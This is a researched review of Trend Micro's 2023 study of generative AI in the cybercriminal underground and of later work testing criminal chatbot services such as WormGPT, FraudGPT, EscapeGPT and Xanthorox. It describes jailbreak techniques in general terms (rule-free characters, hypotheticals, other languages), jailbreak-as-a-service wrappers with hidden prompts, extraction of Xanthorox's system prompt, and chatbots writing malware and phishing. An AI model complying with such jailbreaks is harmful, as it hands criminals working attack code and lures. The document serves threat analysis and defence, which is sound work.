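# Sancho and Ciancaglini's 2023 study of generative AI in the cybercriminal underground

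## The 2023 report and what it saw criminals do with ChatGPT

*Hype vs. Reality*, published on 15 August 2023 by the security company Trend Micro, examines how criminals used generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) in the first months of ChatGPT's popularity. David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini, researchers at the company, read posts and advertisements in the cybercriminal underground, which consists of the forums, marketplaces and chat channels where criminals trade tools, data and advice. They asked whether AI was disrupting the underground as it was disrupting industry, and answered "No." They concluded that criminals used ChatGPT much as everyone else did, though much of the press had expected dreadful new criminal inventions, and that most of the special chatbots sold to criminals, under names such as FraudGPT, were probably scams or disguised access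 to commercial products.

### The authors and their earlier work

Sancho joined Trend Micro in 2002 and is a senior threat researcher there, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *David Sancho*. He and Ciancaglini belong to the company's Forward-Looking Threat Research Team. Ciancaglini and Sancho write in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that the team scouts technology one to three years ahead, including how criminals may use it. That update covers the situation at the end of 2025 and is the fourth in the series that began with the 2023 study. The later instalments carry a different brand because Trend Micro (2026) announced in March 2026 that its enterprise security business would now operate as TrendAI.

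Sancho and Ciancaglini had studied criminal uses of AI well before ChatGPT existed. On 19 November 2020, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI, 2020) announced *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report with Trend Micro and the European police agency Europol. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote it with five others, drawing on a March 2020 workshop with cybercrime investigators. The seven judged that AI-assisted malware was still at an early stage and mostly the work of academics building demonstrations.

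They also searched for it by writing detection rules for three popular machine-learning toolkits and running them over the files held by VirusTotal, a malware analysis service. They counted a file as malicious only if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. Another researcher could repeat that search. The 2023 study relies on reading and contains no comparable search.

### Chatbots, refusals and ways around them

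ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes prose and code on request. Its developer, OpenAI, also trains it to refuse requests that look harmful. These refusals and the fear that the company will track them are the two things that put criminals off commercial chatbots, according to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's May 2024 update.

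A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks ask the chatbot to play a character who has no rules, some present the request as a hypothetical question, and some put it in another language. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so it works only until the developer finds it and trains the model to resist it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes how it behaves for every user. This requires computing power, suitable examples and access to a model that its owner allows others to train.

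Other people's software can also use a commercial model, identifying itself with an API key, a credential that the model's owner issues to an account and can revoke. In their update on 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that malware that asks a commercial model for code while running will stop getting answers once the company notices and revokes the key. They call this a kill switch.

An API key is also all a seller needs to build a wrapper, a front end that passes the user's requests to another company's model, often with hidden instructions added. If those instructions contain a jailbreak, the seller can give the wrapper a menacing name and market it as a criminal AI. Customers type requests and get answers just as they would with a model the seller had trained, so buyers can rarely tell from a forum advertisement alone which of the two is on sale.

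### What forum posts can show

Sancho and Ciancaglini took their examples from the forums Hack Forums, Cracked.io, XSS, BreachForums and Club2CRD, and from Telegram channels. They reproduced screenshots and gave dates and prices for many of the offers. They did not say how many posts they read, over what period, with which search terms, or how they picked the examples. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied the same kind of material and did describe their sample, which was more than 160 forum conversations collected over seven months through a commercial threat-intelligence platform. That sample could still be skewed, but readers know how large a sample a phrase like "most of the conversations" refers to. Readers of the 2023 study have to trust the two researchers' familiarity with the forums, which is considerable.

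Forum posts are good evidence of what criminals discuss and try to sell, but much weaker evidence of what they do. Someone who drafts a phishing email with an ordinary ChatGPT account has no reason to tell a forum about it, and a gang that has found a profitable trick has a good reason to keep quiet. Readers also can't tell from posts whether a tool worked or how many people lost money to it. Sellers exaggerate too, which Sancho and Ciancaglini acknowledged by using words like "supposedly" and "allegedly" with their main examples. Unreported use is a harder problem for them, because a forum that shows no sign of disruption may mean that criminals make little use of AI or that they use it without saying so. The evidence therefore supports a finding of no visible disruption in the places they read much better than a flat "No".

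Trend Micro, which paid for the work, sells security products, and alarm helps sales. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl complain in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that "cyber security marketers" keep announcing an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime. The study's finding of little disruption runs against that commercial interest, which is a modest reason to think that Sancho and Ciancaglini reported what they saw. But a security company can also profit from a reputation for sobriety, and candour does not make up for the lack of a sample. Nor does this reasoning support the study's claim that AI has made it much easier to become a cybercriminal, which is very close to what the marketers say.

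### Code, spam and jailbreaks

The first use that Sancho and Ciancaglini describe is programming. Malware developers asked ChatGPT for a particular function, then pasted the result into a larger program of their own. Their example is a Cracked.io user who offered a "viewbot", a program that fakes an audience, for the music site SoundCloud. ChatGPT had supposedly written almost all of it in response to separate prompts, and the user had put the parts together.

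The viewbot is a minor example for a study of malware, since it cheats a music service and does not break into anyone's computer. The user also had to know which parts to ask for and how to join them, so the post is better evidence that ChatGPT can save a programmer time than that it can give a novice a new skill. Sancho and Ciancaglini say there are many more such cases but describe no other in detail. Later writers have sometimes cited this part of the study for claims it does not support. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, an article published by UNICRI, cites it to support the statement that AI helps malware quickly find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, but the 2023 study describes people using a chatbot to write code and no malware with that ability.

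Spam provides a better example. GoMailPro, a program used mainly by criminals, sends email through accounts at Gmail, Outlook, ProtonMail and several other providers. On 17 April 2023 its developer announced in the program's sales thread that it now included ChatGPT, so that customers could draft their spam without leaving the program. This is still a seller's claim, but the seller had an existing product and paying customers, and evidently thought they would want the feature. By May 2024 TrendAI's researchers had found a similar feature in a second toolkit, called Predator.

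ChatGPT appeals to spammers because it is good at writing the persuasive text they need, in large amounts and in many languages. The May 2024 update describes translation as one of the most disruptive features for criminals, because it let some groups target countries whose languages they could not write.

The third use is sharing jailbreaks. Hack Forums had opened a section called "Dark AI", where most of the discussion was about getting round ChatGPT's refusals or finding a criminal alternative to it. In one popular thread, users shared variants of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak that has ChatGPT answer as a second character free of its usual limits. A website called Jailbreak Chat collected such prompts and let visitors vote on them. Sancho and Ciancaglini describe a game of cat and mouse in which OpenAI kept disabling the prompts that worked and users kept writing new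 ones.

The effort criminals put into jailbreaking ChatGPT suggests that its refusals were a nuisance to them. But a request for a friendly email from a bank, or for a script that plays a song many times, need not look criminal, and ChatGPT might well answer it without a jailbreak. This kind of misuse leaves the least trace on forums because nobody needs to ask for help with it. For requests that ChatGPT did refuse, the two researchers expected someone to start selling access to an already jailbroken version, perhaps with an anonymous account included.

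Sancho and Ciancaglini saw no meaningful discussion of Llama or Falcon, models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. They also saw none about the image generators Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, or about adversarial AI, which means attacks on AI systems themselves. These absences matter as much to their argument as what they found. Criminals with serious ambitions in AI ought to have cared about downloadable models, since no company can revoke access to a copy on someone else's computer. Sancho and Ciancaglini explain the lack of interest by saying that ChatGPT already worked well enough. They thought one chatbot seller, the maker of WormGPT, was probably an exception.

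The explanation is plausible and fits what criminals did discuss on the forums. But a negative finding depends especially on how thorough the search was, and the study gives only the list of names. That list also includes GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 ran the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. So criminals were plainly interested in the product, whatever they called the model inside it, but they weren't discussing how to build things with models.

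### Nothing groundbreaking, and a lower bar

In their conclusion, Sancho and Ciancaglini write that criminal advances in AI are "not groundbreaking" and move "at the same pace as in every other industry". Earlier, they write that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal "has been tremendously lowered". They say anyone without scruples can now start making malware without knowing how to code, and can write convincing lures in a language they do not speak.

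Both statements can be true, since AI might produce no new kind of crime and still let many more people commit the old kinds. But if the barrier to entry had dropped that far, one would expect many newcomers, and the study offers no count of them. Sancho and Ciancaglini "derive" the lower barrier from what ChatGPT can do rather than from anything they observed on the forums. They also expected the whole assessment to be out of date within three months.

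Accounts of this work, including the authors' own later ones, tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The 2023 report's main claim is that criminal use of AI fell short of what the media feared. The press had imagined new criminal inventions, but the forum posts, which are fairly direct evidence, showed a viewbot, a spam tool and a lot of chat about jailbreaks. Sancho and Ciancaglini have kept to this view. According to the summary on Sancho's TrendAI author page, their November 2026 article with Salvatore Gariuolo argues that AI "has yet to create new cybercrime" and is industrialising the old kind.

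The 2023 study says that criminals were adopting AI at the same pace as legitimate businesses. The claim that they adopt it more slowly first appears in TrendAI's update of May 2024, which puts criminal adoption behind that of "their industry counterparts" while also stating that the conclusions of the previous year "have not changed". According to the update, the 2023 study called the pace "rather conservative", especially given how fast new AI products were coming out. That compares criminals with the speed of product releases, which ordinary companies could just as easily fail to match. When the authors presented the work in San Francisco that week, SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) quoted the message that criminals were "[still] lagging behind", and its headline compared them with defenders.

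The 2024 claim rests on the economic argument that criminals motivated by money want little effort and little risk, so they will switch to a new tool only if it beats what already works. This is a sensible explanation of why a lag might exist, but measuring one would require adoption rates for both criminals and legitimate users. The update says up to 92% of software developers were using LLMs but gives no figure for criminals. By July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini were writing in *Surging Hype* that criminal abuse of generative AI was developing "at a blazing pace". That is hard to reconcile with the tone of the May update, though criminal use could be growing fast and still lag behind legitimate use.

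The claim about skill is the oldest of the three. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol predicted in 2020 that AI sold as a service would "lower the barrier to entry" for criminals, and according to the update on 2025 the barrier "has collapsed". But the 2020 report also describes crime-as-a-service, the trade in ready-made tools and services that lets people with little technical knowledge carry out attacks. A novice in 2023 could therefore already buy much of what ChatGPT might help to write, so the claim depends on how much a chatbot adds to what was already for sale. It probably adds a lot for language, since anyone can check that ChatGPT writes fluent German. Its value for code is much less clear, because a working program still has to reach a victim, get past security software and bring in money. Lyne and MacColl argue that new business models have driven cybercrime more than new technical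 abilities have, so even a real fall in the skill required need not bring a matching rise in crime.

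## The chatbots advertised to criminals in 2023

From June 2023, criminals who were tired of ChatGPT's refusals could pay for a chatbot that supposedly had none. Sancho and Ciancaglini examined eight of these products, which went on sale between late June and early August. Their later articles use the term "criminal LLM" for any chatbot advertised to criminals as free of refusals, whatever software runs behind it. Only WormGPT looked to them like a custom model, meaning one that its seller had trained or fine-tuned.

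### WormGPT

WormGPT's seller, who used the name Last, announced on Hack Forums in March 2023 that the chatbot was in development. He promised fast and stable replies, no length limit, no censorship and strong privacy. Sales began on 28 June, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, an article by a security company's researchers. Access cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private setup cost €5,000. In July Last also advertised it on Exploit, a Russian-language forum.

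In his posts, Last dismissed jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT as unreliable and described WormGPT as a fully customised system outside OpenAI's control. He gave more detail to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had traced the account to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal (Krebs on Security, 2023). The programmer said that roughly 200 customers had paid, that other people had done about two thirds of the work, and that the service had run since its launch on GPT-J 6B, an open-source model from 2021. According to The Decoder, WormGPT's makers had supposedly trained the model further on malware data, which they would not disclose.

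Last also told Krebs that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. An uncensored model is one that answers harmful requests without refusing. By then WormGPT was no longer fully uncensored, because its makers had started blocking subjects such as ransomware and financial crime. Yet in late July Last was still assuring forum users that it would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. His conflicting statements to customers and a journalist are a reason for caution about his account of the model too.

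Sales stopped on 8 August, the day Krebs published the interview, although Outpost24 dates the closing announcement to the 9th. Last blamed media attention for the closure. In his closing statement, quoted in Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, he called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better.

Outpost24 gives a longer version of the statement, in which Last names GPT-J 6B and says that anyone could get similar results from "the same uncensored model". He was admitting that his product had no real advantage while still maintaining that it ran on its own model. Without that context, the shorter version sounds like a confession that WormGPT was a wrapper. If the public version of GPT-J gives similar results, though, the extra training achieved little or never happened.

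Users on Hack Forums and XSS, another Russian-language forum, accused Last of running a scam, and one complained that his licence had stopped working. The licence had presumably worked before, so his complaint was about a real service that had disappeared. Outpost24 reports other signs that the service was real. On 21 July a customer published the address of WormGPT's API, which had no password or other check, so anyone with the address could use the chatbot for free. Outpost24's researchers also located the machine that hosted the customers' login page. None of this evidence shows which model produced the answers.

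Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was "most likely" the only real custom model on Hack Forums. Their evidence was the seller's denials, a specific and plausible base model, and several months of reported development, but they acknowledged that they did not know the fine-tuning data. This is decent evidence that WormGPT ran on something other than ChatGPT. The only evidence for fine-tuning is the seller's word, and he may not have built WormGPT, since Outpost24 concluded that he handled sales for a developer called darkstux. An unmodified copy of GPT-J behind a chat page would fit nearly everything that outsiders saw.

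Sancho and Ciancaglini may have become less confident that WormGPT was a real criminal LLM. In May 2024 they still counted it as the only one they had found, but two months later they wrote that they had "yet to see actual criminal LLMs", which, taken literally, makes no exception for WormGPT.

### Four products from one Telegram channel

On 22 July 2023 a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began advertising an unnamed AI service for $90 a month. It would supposedly write malicious code, build phishing sites and find places to use stolen payment cards. Within days the channel was selling named products: FraudGPT at $90 a month, DarkBARD at $100, DarkBERT at $110, and DarkGPT at $200 for lifetime access. The advertisements didn't clearly explain what a customer got for the extra money.

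Prices also varied between markets. *FraudGPT*, an early report on the product by the security company Netenrich, gives $200 a month and up to $1,700 a year. LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* records both the low and the high prices. Its author could not tell whether the seller was charging as much as buyers in each market would pay or someone else was imitating him.

The channel claimed more than 3,000 successful users, which would be remarkable for a new product. Outpost24 found that the seller, CanadianKingpin12, had boasted in a general advertisement of over 3,000 confirmed sales as a fraud vendor since 2019, so the figure probably counted his earlier sales of other things.

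CanadianKingpin12 described himself as a reseller and wrote, "I am not involved in the creation or development of this bot." If that was true, he may not have known what he was selling. The statement could also have helped him deflect customers' complaints. From 3 August he deleted the advertisements, emptied his forum posts and took down his demonstration videos. Sancho and Ciancaglini later cited the quick removal among their reasons for suspecting a scam. But Last also removed his videos, even though WormGPT had been a working service, and fear of exposure would explain why both men did so.

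Some researchers took the products more seriously. Basan (2023) reports in *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* that Daniel Kelley of the security company SlashNext approached the seller posing as a buyer. Kelley saw the move from WormGPT to FraudGPT to DarkBERT in under a month as a sign of rapid progress. He also speculated that the seller had obtained a real research model called DarkBERT under false pretences.

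That model exists and belongs to the South Korean company S2W, whose name the 2023 study misspells as "SW2". Jin, Jang and colleagues (*DarkBERT*, 2023) collected about 6.1 million pages from the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software such as Tor. They then trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, on the text for about 15 days. They used the new model to sort pages by topic, detect sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data, and find forum threads worth an analyst's attention.

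Sancho and Ciancaglini thought the criminal product probably only shared a name with S2W's model, because S2W did not seem to offer the model to outsiders. The model's design is a better reason to think so. S2W explains that its DarkBERT is an encoder, which converts text into numbers representing its meaning, unlike a conversational model such as ChatGPT. It can suggest a word for a gap in a sentence but can't hold a conversation or write a program on request, so even a stolen copy would not have been the advertised chatbot.

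### WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT

Three more products came from sellers with no visible connection to Cashflow Cartel or to one another. WolfGPT appeared on 28 July on a Telegram channel called KEP TEAM, advertised in Arabic as outclassing both WormGPT and ChatGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini found one screenshot, and some public code for a ChatGPT wrapper that they thought might be unrelated. Sophos researchers saw a user on XSS share WolfGPT as a code repository, which makes it more likely that the code is related to WolfGPT. *Malla*, a 2024 study of criminal chatbot services by Lin, Liao and colleagues, lists WolfGPT's price as $150.

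XXXGPT appeared on XSS a day later for $90 a month, with the promise of "a dedicated team of five experts". Sancho and Ciancaglini found no user feedback on it, but Sophos did. One forum user asked whether the product was anything more than a jailbreak prompt, and another tried the demo and still got refusals. A model built for criminals would have little reason to refuse them, so XXXGPT may have been a wrapper whose jailbreak OpenAI had disabled.

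Evil-GPT was advertised on BreachForums on 9 August as an alternative to WormGPT, for $10. A user who said he had tested it reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI key. If he was telling the truth, this is good evidence that Evil-GPT was a wrapper around an OpenAI model, because a program that runs its own model wouldn't need that key.

Sancho and Ciancaglini took up another user's suggestion that a wrapper might still be a bargain at $10 if it included a key unconnected to the buyer's own account, up-to-date jailbreaks and a VPN, which hides the user's internet address. Buyers who had to supply their own key would pay OpenAI for every request and get no anonymity. If the seller supplied the key, a single $10 payment would have to cover all the buyer's requests, which makes sense mainly if the key was stolen and its owner was paying the bill. The tester's remark suggests that buyers needed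 their own. Sophos quotes a user who found Evil-GPT inaccurate on criminal questions and poor at complex malware, but thought it might be worth having to play with.

The table gives the prices that Sancho and Ciancaglini recorded, except for WolfGPT's, which comes from Lin and colleagues.

| Product | Where advertised | Price | Evidence of what it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | Hack Forums, Exploit | €100 a month, €550 a year, €5,000 private setup | A working service; only the seller's word for the model |
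| FraudGPT | Cashflow Cartel | $90 a month | The seller's advertisements and demonstration videos |
| DarkBARD | Cashflow Cartel | $100 a month | The seller's claims |
| DarkBERT | Cashflow Cartel | $110 a month | The seller's claims and a video |
| DarkGPT | Cashflow Cartel | $200 for life | The seller's claims and the pricing |
| WolfGPT | KEP TEAM, XSS | $150 | A screenshot and code for a ChatGPT wrapper |
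| XXXGPT | XSS | $90 a month | A user's report that the demonstration still refused requests |
| Evil-GPT | BreachForums | $10 | A tester's report that it needed an OpenAI key |

### Scams, disguised wrappers and honest ones

Sancho and Ciancaglini focused their argument mainly on the four Cashflow Cartel products. WormGPT had reportedly taken a team months to develop, so they thought it very unlikely that anyone had developed four custom models at once and paid for the computing each would need. They also found no concrete proof that any of the four worked. They saw a further hint in DarkGPT's price, which was a single payment for life. A hosted model costs the seller money with every request, so a one-time payment makes more sense for a script that the buyer runs himself.

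Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that the four products were most likely wrappers that used stolen accounts, a VPN and jailbreaks to pass requests to ChatGPT or Google's chatbot Bard. Sophos found many stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale, especially on BreachForums.

The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because the figure of several months comes from WormGPT's seller and fine-tuning an existing model need not take that long. Jin and colleagues trained each version of DarkBERT in about 15 days, though their model was much smaller than GPT-J and they had to collect and clean the text first. A seller could also have sold one fine-tuned model under four names. TrendAI's 2024 update attributes the lack of successors to WormGPT to the high cost of training "a whole new foundation model", but WormGPT's seller never claimed to have trained one. Still, selling a wrapper under four names would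 have been cheaper than training or fine-tuning even one model.

DarkGPT's price is only weak evidence that it was a script. Outpost24's fuller price list shows that lifetime access to DarkBARD and DarkBERT was also sold, for $1,000 and $1,250, so a one-off payment doesn't show that a product was a script. DarkGPT was unusual in being so cheap and having no monthly option.

The lack of proof matters more, but Sancho and Ciancaglini may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. It is evidence against a working wrapper as well as against a custom model, because a seller with a working wrapper could easily let a doubter try it. On this evidence, FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT are at least as likely to be scams as wrappers. TrendAI's update likewise describes FraudGPT as possibly a scam, though it allows that such products might also be botched projects.

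"Scam" here can mean that a seller takes the money and delivers nothing, so the only victim is another criminal. It can also mean that he delivers a wrapper, which he may pass off as a new model or sell for what it is. TrendAI had found both kinds of wrapper by 2024. EscapeGPT's advertisement openly offered a jailbreak of OpenAI's models, while BlackhatGPT's seller presented a similar product as original. Customers of either could get the same help with a phishing email.

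The 2023 study blurs this distinction when it says that wrappers would be just "a clever way to scam customers", since it also accepts, when discussing Evil-GPT, that a wrapper might be good value. The distinction was still blurred in 2024, when SecurityWeek reported that Trend Micro had classed Evil-GPT, FraudGPT and five others as potential scams.

Demonstrations in advertisements can't settle the matter either. LevelBlue's author could not rule out that WormGPT's published samples were fakes. He gave ChatGPT the same tasks in innocent-sounding words and got a comparable Python script and a usable phishing email, so even genuine samples would not show which model had written them. The advertisements are reason to seriously doubt that one fraud vendor had four new models to sell within a week, but they can't show which of his products, if any, a paying customer would have received. Finding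 out required buying access or examining the software, as Lin and colleagues later did with several of the services.

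## What researchers found when they bought or probed the services

The best early check on the 2023 advertisements came from Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, who tried to buy the services. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering the period from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords related to language models, used GPT-4 to filter the results and then read the remaining listings. They found 25 listings for 14 services and obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples.

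Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT in cryptocurrency, but never received the access that the websites promised to email automatically. This is evidence that FraudGPT was a plain scam rather than the disguised wrapper that Sancho and Ciancaglini had thought more likely. DarkBERT's seller grew suspicious when Lin and colleagues asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. They did obtain a product called DarkGPT, which cost 78 cents for 50 messages. Cashflow Cartel's pricing was very different, so the two products probably shared only a name.

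WormGPT differs because Outpost24 had good evidence that it once worked. Lin and colleagues don't say when they paid for it, and they may have done so after the service closed. The seller announced the closure in early August 2023, but the shop's website was still up in June 2024.

Lin and colleagues also estimated that WormGPT earned $28,325 from 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That figure is almost certainly too high. They valued the 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether received at $26,783 and $1,542, which implies prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether. That summer, a bitcoin cost less than $31,000 and an ether more than $1,500. The two dollar amounts look like the prices of one whole coin each. Multiplying them by the coins received gives roughly $10,200, or about $121 per payment, close to the monthly price of €109 that they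 list. The seller may have had other addresses, but the known ones suggest a modest business.

### The models behind the names

Lin and colleagues read the source code when sellers delivered it, and examined the traffic between the site and their own computer when a service ran on a website. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT sent requests to two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. BadGPT and XXXGPT used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. EscapeGPT's traffic also included the name GPT-3.5 and a setting for a jailbreak. DarkGPT used Davinci-003, according to its chat page. FreedomGPT's public code indicated that it used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a downloadable model based on Meta's Llama 2.

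A label in a service's traffic or on its chat page could be false, so Lin and colleagues checked the last three services with an independent method. They collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a classifier to tell which model had written an answer, which it did with precision and recall of 0.87. The classifier could choose only among those six, so it could not have recognised any other model. It identified GPT-3.5 for EscapeGPT, Davinci-003 for DarkGPT and the Llama model for FreedomGPT, and all three results agreed with the other clues.

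Six of the seven services whose models Lin and colleagues identified therefore ran on OpenAI models. The other two of the nine, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts that cost ten of Hack Forums' own tokens. These results strongly support the wrapper hypothesis for the services the team could test, and they settle the doubts about Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and XXXGPT. They are much weaker evidence about the five services the team never obtained, which include WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most famous.

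Lin and colleagues' main table gives the infrastructure of five services as "Uncensored LLM", but only one of them, FreedomGPT, ran on a model that anyone could download and keep. The researchers count Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as uncensored because WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used them without a jailbreak. These OpenAI models were commercial and available only through the company, and when it retired them on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. The table also puts EscapeGPT in this group, although the text links it to a jailbroken GPT-3.5. When discussing prices, Lin and colleagues also count WormGPT among the fine-tuned services, though they never got to use it.

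Lin and colleagues found the same dependence on commercial models outside the criminal markets. Poe and FlowGPT are public websites where users build chatbots by choosing an existing model and writing instructions for it. The researchers found 198 chatbots there that produced malicious code, phishing emails or phishing pages on request. Of these, 180 used OpenAI models, 16 used Anthropic's, and two used Pygmalion-13B, a downloadable model. These chatbots were free to try, so it is unclear what customers on Hack Forums gained by paying.

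### What the wrappers could do in 2023

Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services 31 malicious requests, most of them taken from the sellers' advertisements, and repeated each request three times. They then checked whether the resulting code compiled and whether it evaded the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. About 67% of EscapeGPT's answers to the coding requests passed both checks, as did 63% of DarkGPT's and 5% of XXXGPT's. Higher prices did not reliably bring better results, since BadGPT cost $120 a month and had a pass rate of 19%, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and had a pass rate of 52%.

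Code that compiles isn't necessarily harmful, so two security professionals examined 30 samples that had passed, half from the services and half from the free chatbots. Four were harmless, and the others did things such as deleting files, stealing browser cookies or giving an attacker remote control of a computer. A wrapper could therefore be useful to a criminal even if its seller had lied about the model. Passing VirusTotal is a weaker result than it sounds, because antivirus engines are best at recognising known malware and these programs were new.

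The services did badly at harder tasks. Lin and colleagues asked them for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, software for call centres, and set up a vulnerable copy to attack. The services wrote 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. But seven programs, including some written for a third flaw, succeeded against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application used for teaching.

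The chatbots' phishing was also worse than what criminals already had. In an online survey with 83 valid responses, participants identified 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, against 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The figures for phishing websites were 73% and 58%. Participants were suspicious in general, marking more than a third of harmless emails as phishing. They saw no sender addresses or links, which give away many real attempts.

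Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in actual attacks. VirusTotal had no earlier report of any of the malicious programs, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled what the services had written. This is weak evidence that attackers weren't using the output, since a chatbot words its answer differently each time and other customers would have made different requests.

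All these scores are from 2023 and measure models that are now obsolete. A wrapper is as capable as the model it connects to, so the same business using a 2026 model would produce far better code. The finding about who supplies the model is less outdated than the scores.

### Jailbreak-as-a-service

By May 2024, TrendAI's researchers were calling this trade "jailbreak-as-a-service". Sellers offer an anonymous connection to a commercial model, usually ChatGPT, and a jailbreak that they replace whenever the model's developer disables it. Sancho and Ciancaglini had predicted such services in August 2023, although they already existed by then. CodeGPT had been on Hack Forums since April and XXXGPT since July.

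LoopGPT's seller, like EscapeGPT's, openly offered a jailbreak. LoopGPT had no website of its own and ran on FlowGPT, where its maker only had to choose a model and write the instructions. BlackhatGPT's seller passed it off as an original model with videos of it writing malicious code, but one video showed the service's web address. When TrendAI's researchers connected to that address, they found a chat page that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI.

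The Indiana researchers received EscapeGPT, which cost about $65 a month and wrote the best code of the nine services. They also paid for BlackhatGPT, the most expensive on the list at $199 a month, but never received it, even though it was a real wrapper. Two products prove little, but sellers could evidently describe a jailbreak honestly and still sell it.

When a customer asks a wrapper for malware, the request first goes to the seller's front end, where the model's developer can't see it. The front end adds its hidden instructions and sends everything to the developer's servers with an API key. The developer can then see which account the key belongs to, how heavily the account uses the model and what the text says. It can block the request, or revoke the key and so stop the service for every customer who depends on it. A wrapper that attaches the same instructions to every request also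 leaves a repeated pattern, which should be easier to spot than one person trying out jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues released the jailbreaks they had collected partly so that developers could improve their filters.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. If the model complies, the developer can check the answer before sending it back, and may recognise malicious code even when the request was disguised. The front end shows the customer a reply only after these steps, under whatever name the seller has invented. The developer can also review its records later and close related accounts.

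This arrangement gives the customer some anonymity, because the developer sees the seller's account instead of the customer's. But the seller can read everything the customer types, so a criminal who avoids OpenAI for fear of being tracked has to rely on another criminal's promise of privacy.

Renting makes sense for the seller. Someone who fine-tunes a model has to pay for the training before the first customer arrives, and then keep a machine running whether or not anyone uses it. A wrapper costs money only when a customer sends a request, and with a stolen API key it costs the seller nothing. EscapeGPT's rented model was also better. FreedomGPT, which used a downloadable model, produced code that compiled in 21% of cases, less than a third of EscapeGPT's rate. When the developer releases a stronger model, the seller can usually switch to it without doing any research.

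The drawback is that the seller depends on a company that wants to stop him. The three Davinci services ended suddenly, although only because OpenAI was retiring old products. Because of this dependence, TrendAI's researchers didn't rule out a successor to WormGPT. They noted that fine-tuning was getting cheaper and open models were improving, and they counted more than 6,700 language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them.

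### Xanthorox

Xanthorox looked like a possible successor. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on darknet forums from February 2025. He claimed it ran custom models on his own servers and didn't use any outside company's API. The web version cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency, and a package with custom fine-tuning cost $2,500 a year. He also ran a YouTube channel and said the product was for ethical hacking and security research.

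Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The article is undated, but Trend Micro seems to have published a Japanese translation in November 2025, so the original had probably appeared by then. The researchers asked Xanthorox for two programs, one to run hidden code on Windows and one to disguise JavaScript, and judged both effective and clearly explained. Xanthorox did much worse as a source of information. It had no working internet access, lacked information about fairly recent vulnerabilities and had no stolen data to offer. It also answered in the voice of a flirtatious woman, which the researchers found annoying.

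The researchers then asked Xanthorox for its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Xanthorox readily output the prompt, and the text was the same on repeated attempts. Much of it was a jailbreak, with instructions to ignore rules and moral limits. A developer with his own model could have avoided the need for one by choosing a free model that doesn't refuse requests. When asked what it ran on, Xanthorox repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which Google offers only on its own infrastructure.

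Language models often get facts about themselves wrong, so a chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence. The researchers also inferred the exact version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from Xanthorox's statement about how much text it could handle at once. The English article gives this limit as 72,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but Trend Micro's Japanese translation, *サイバー犯罪者に注目されるLLMサービス「Xanthorox」の実態を分析*, gives 32,768. Only the smaller number fits Gemini Pro 1.0, so the exact version is uncertain.

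Google checked its own records and told Sancho and colleagues that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of its policy, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on any of the above. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the service ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that its developer had joined them together with open-source tools. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox. Google's account is the best evidence available about any of these services because Google was supplying the model.

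Sancho and colleagues believed that Xanthorox's developer had fine-tuned Gemini, mainly to remove refusals and install the persona, but their evidence does not confirm this. They got the description of the training data from the chatbot itself, and a long system prompt could produce the same behaviour. They were also unable to test Agentex, a separate product that supposedly turned a description of ransomware into a finished program.

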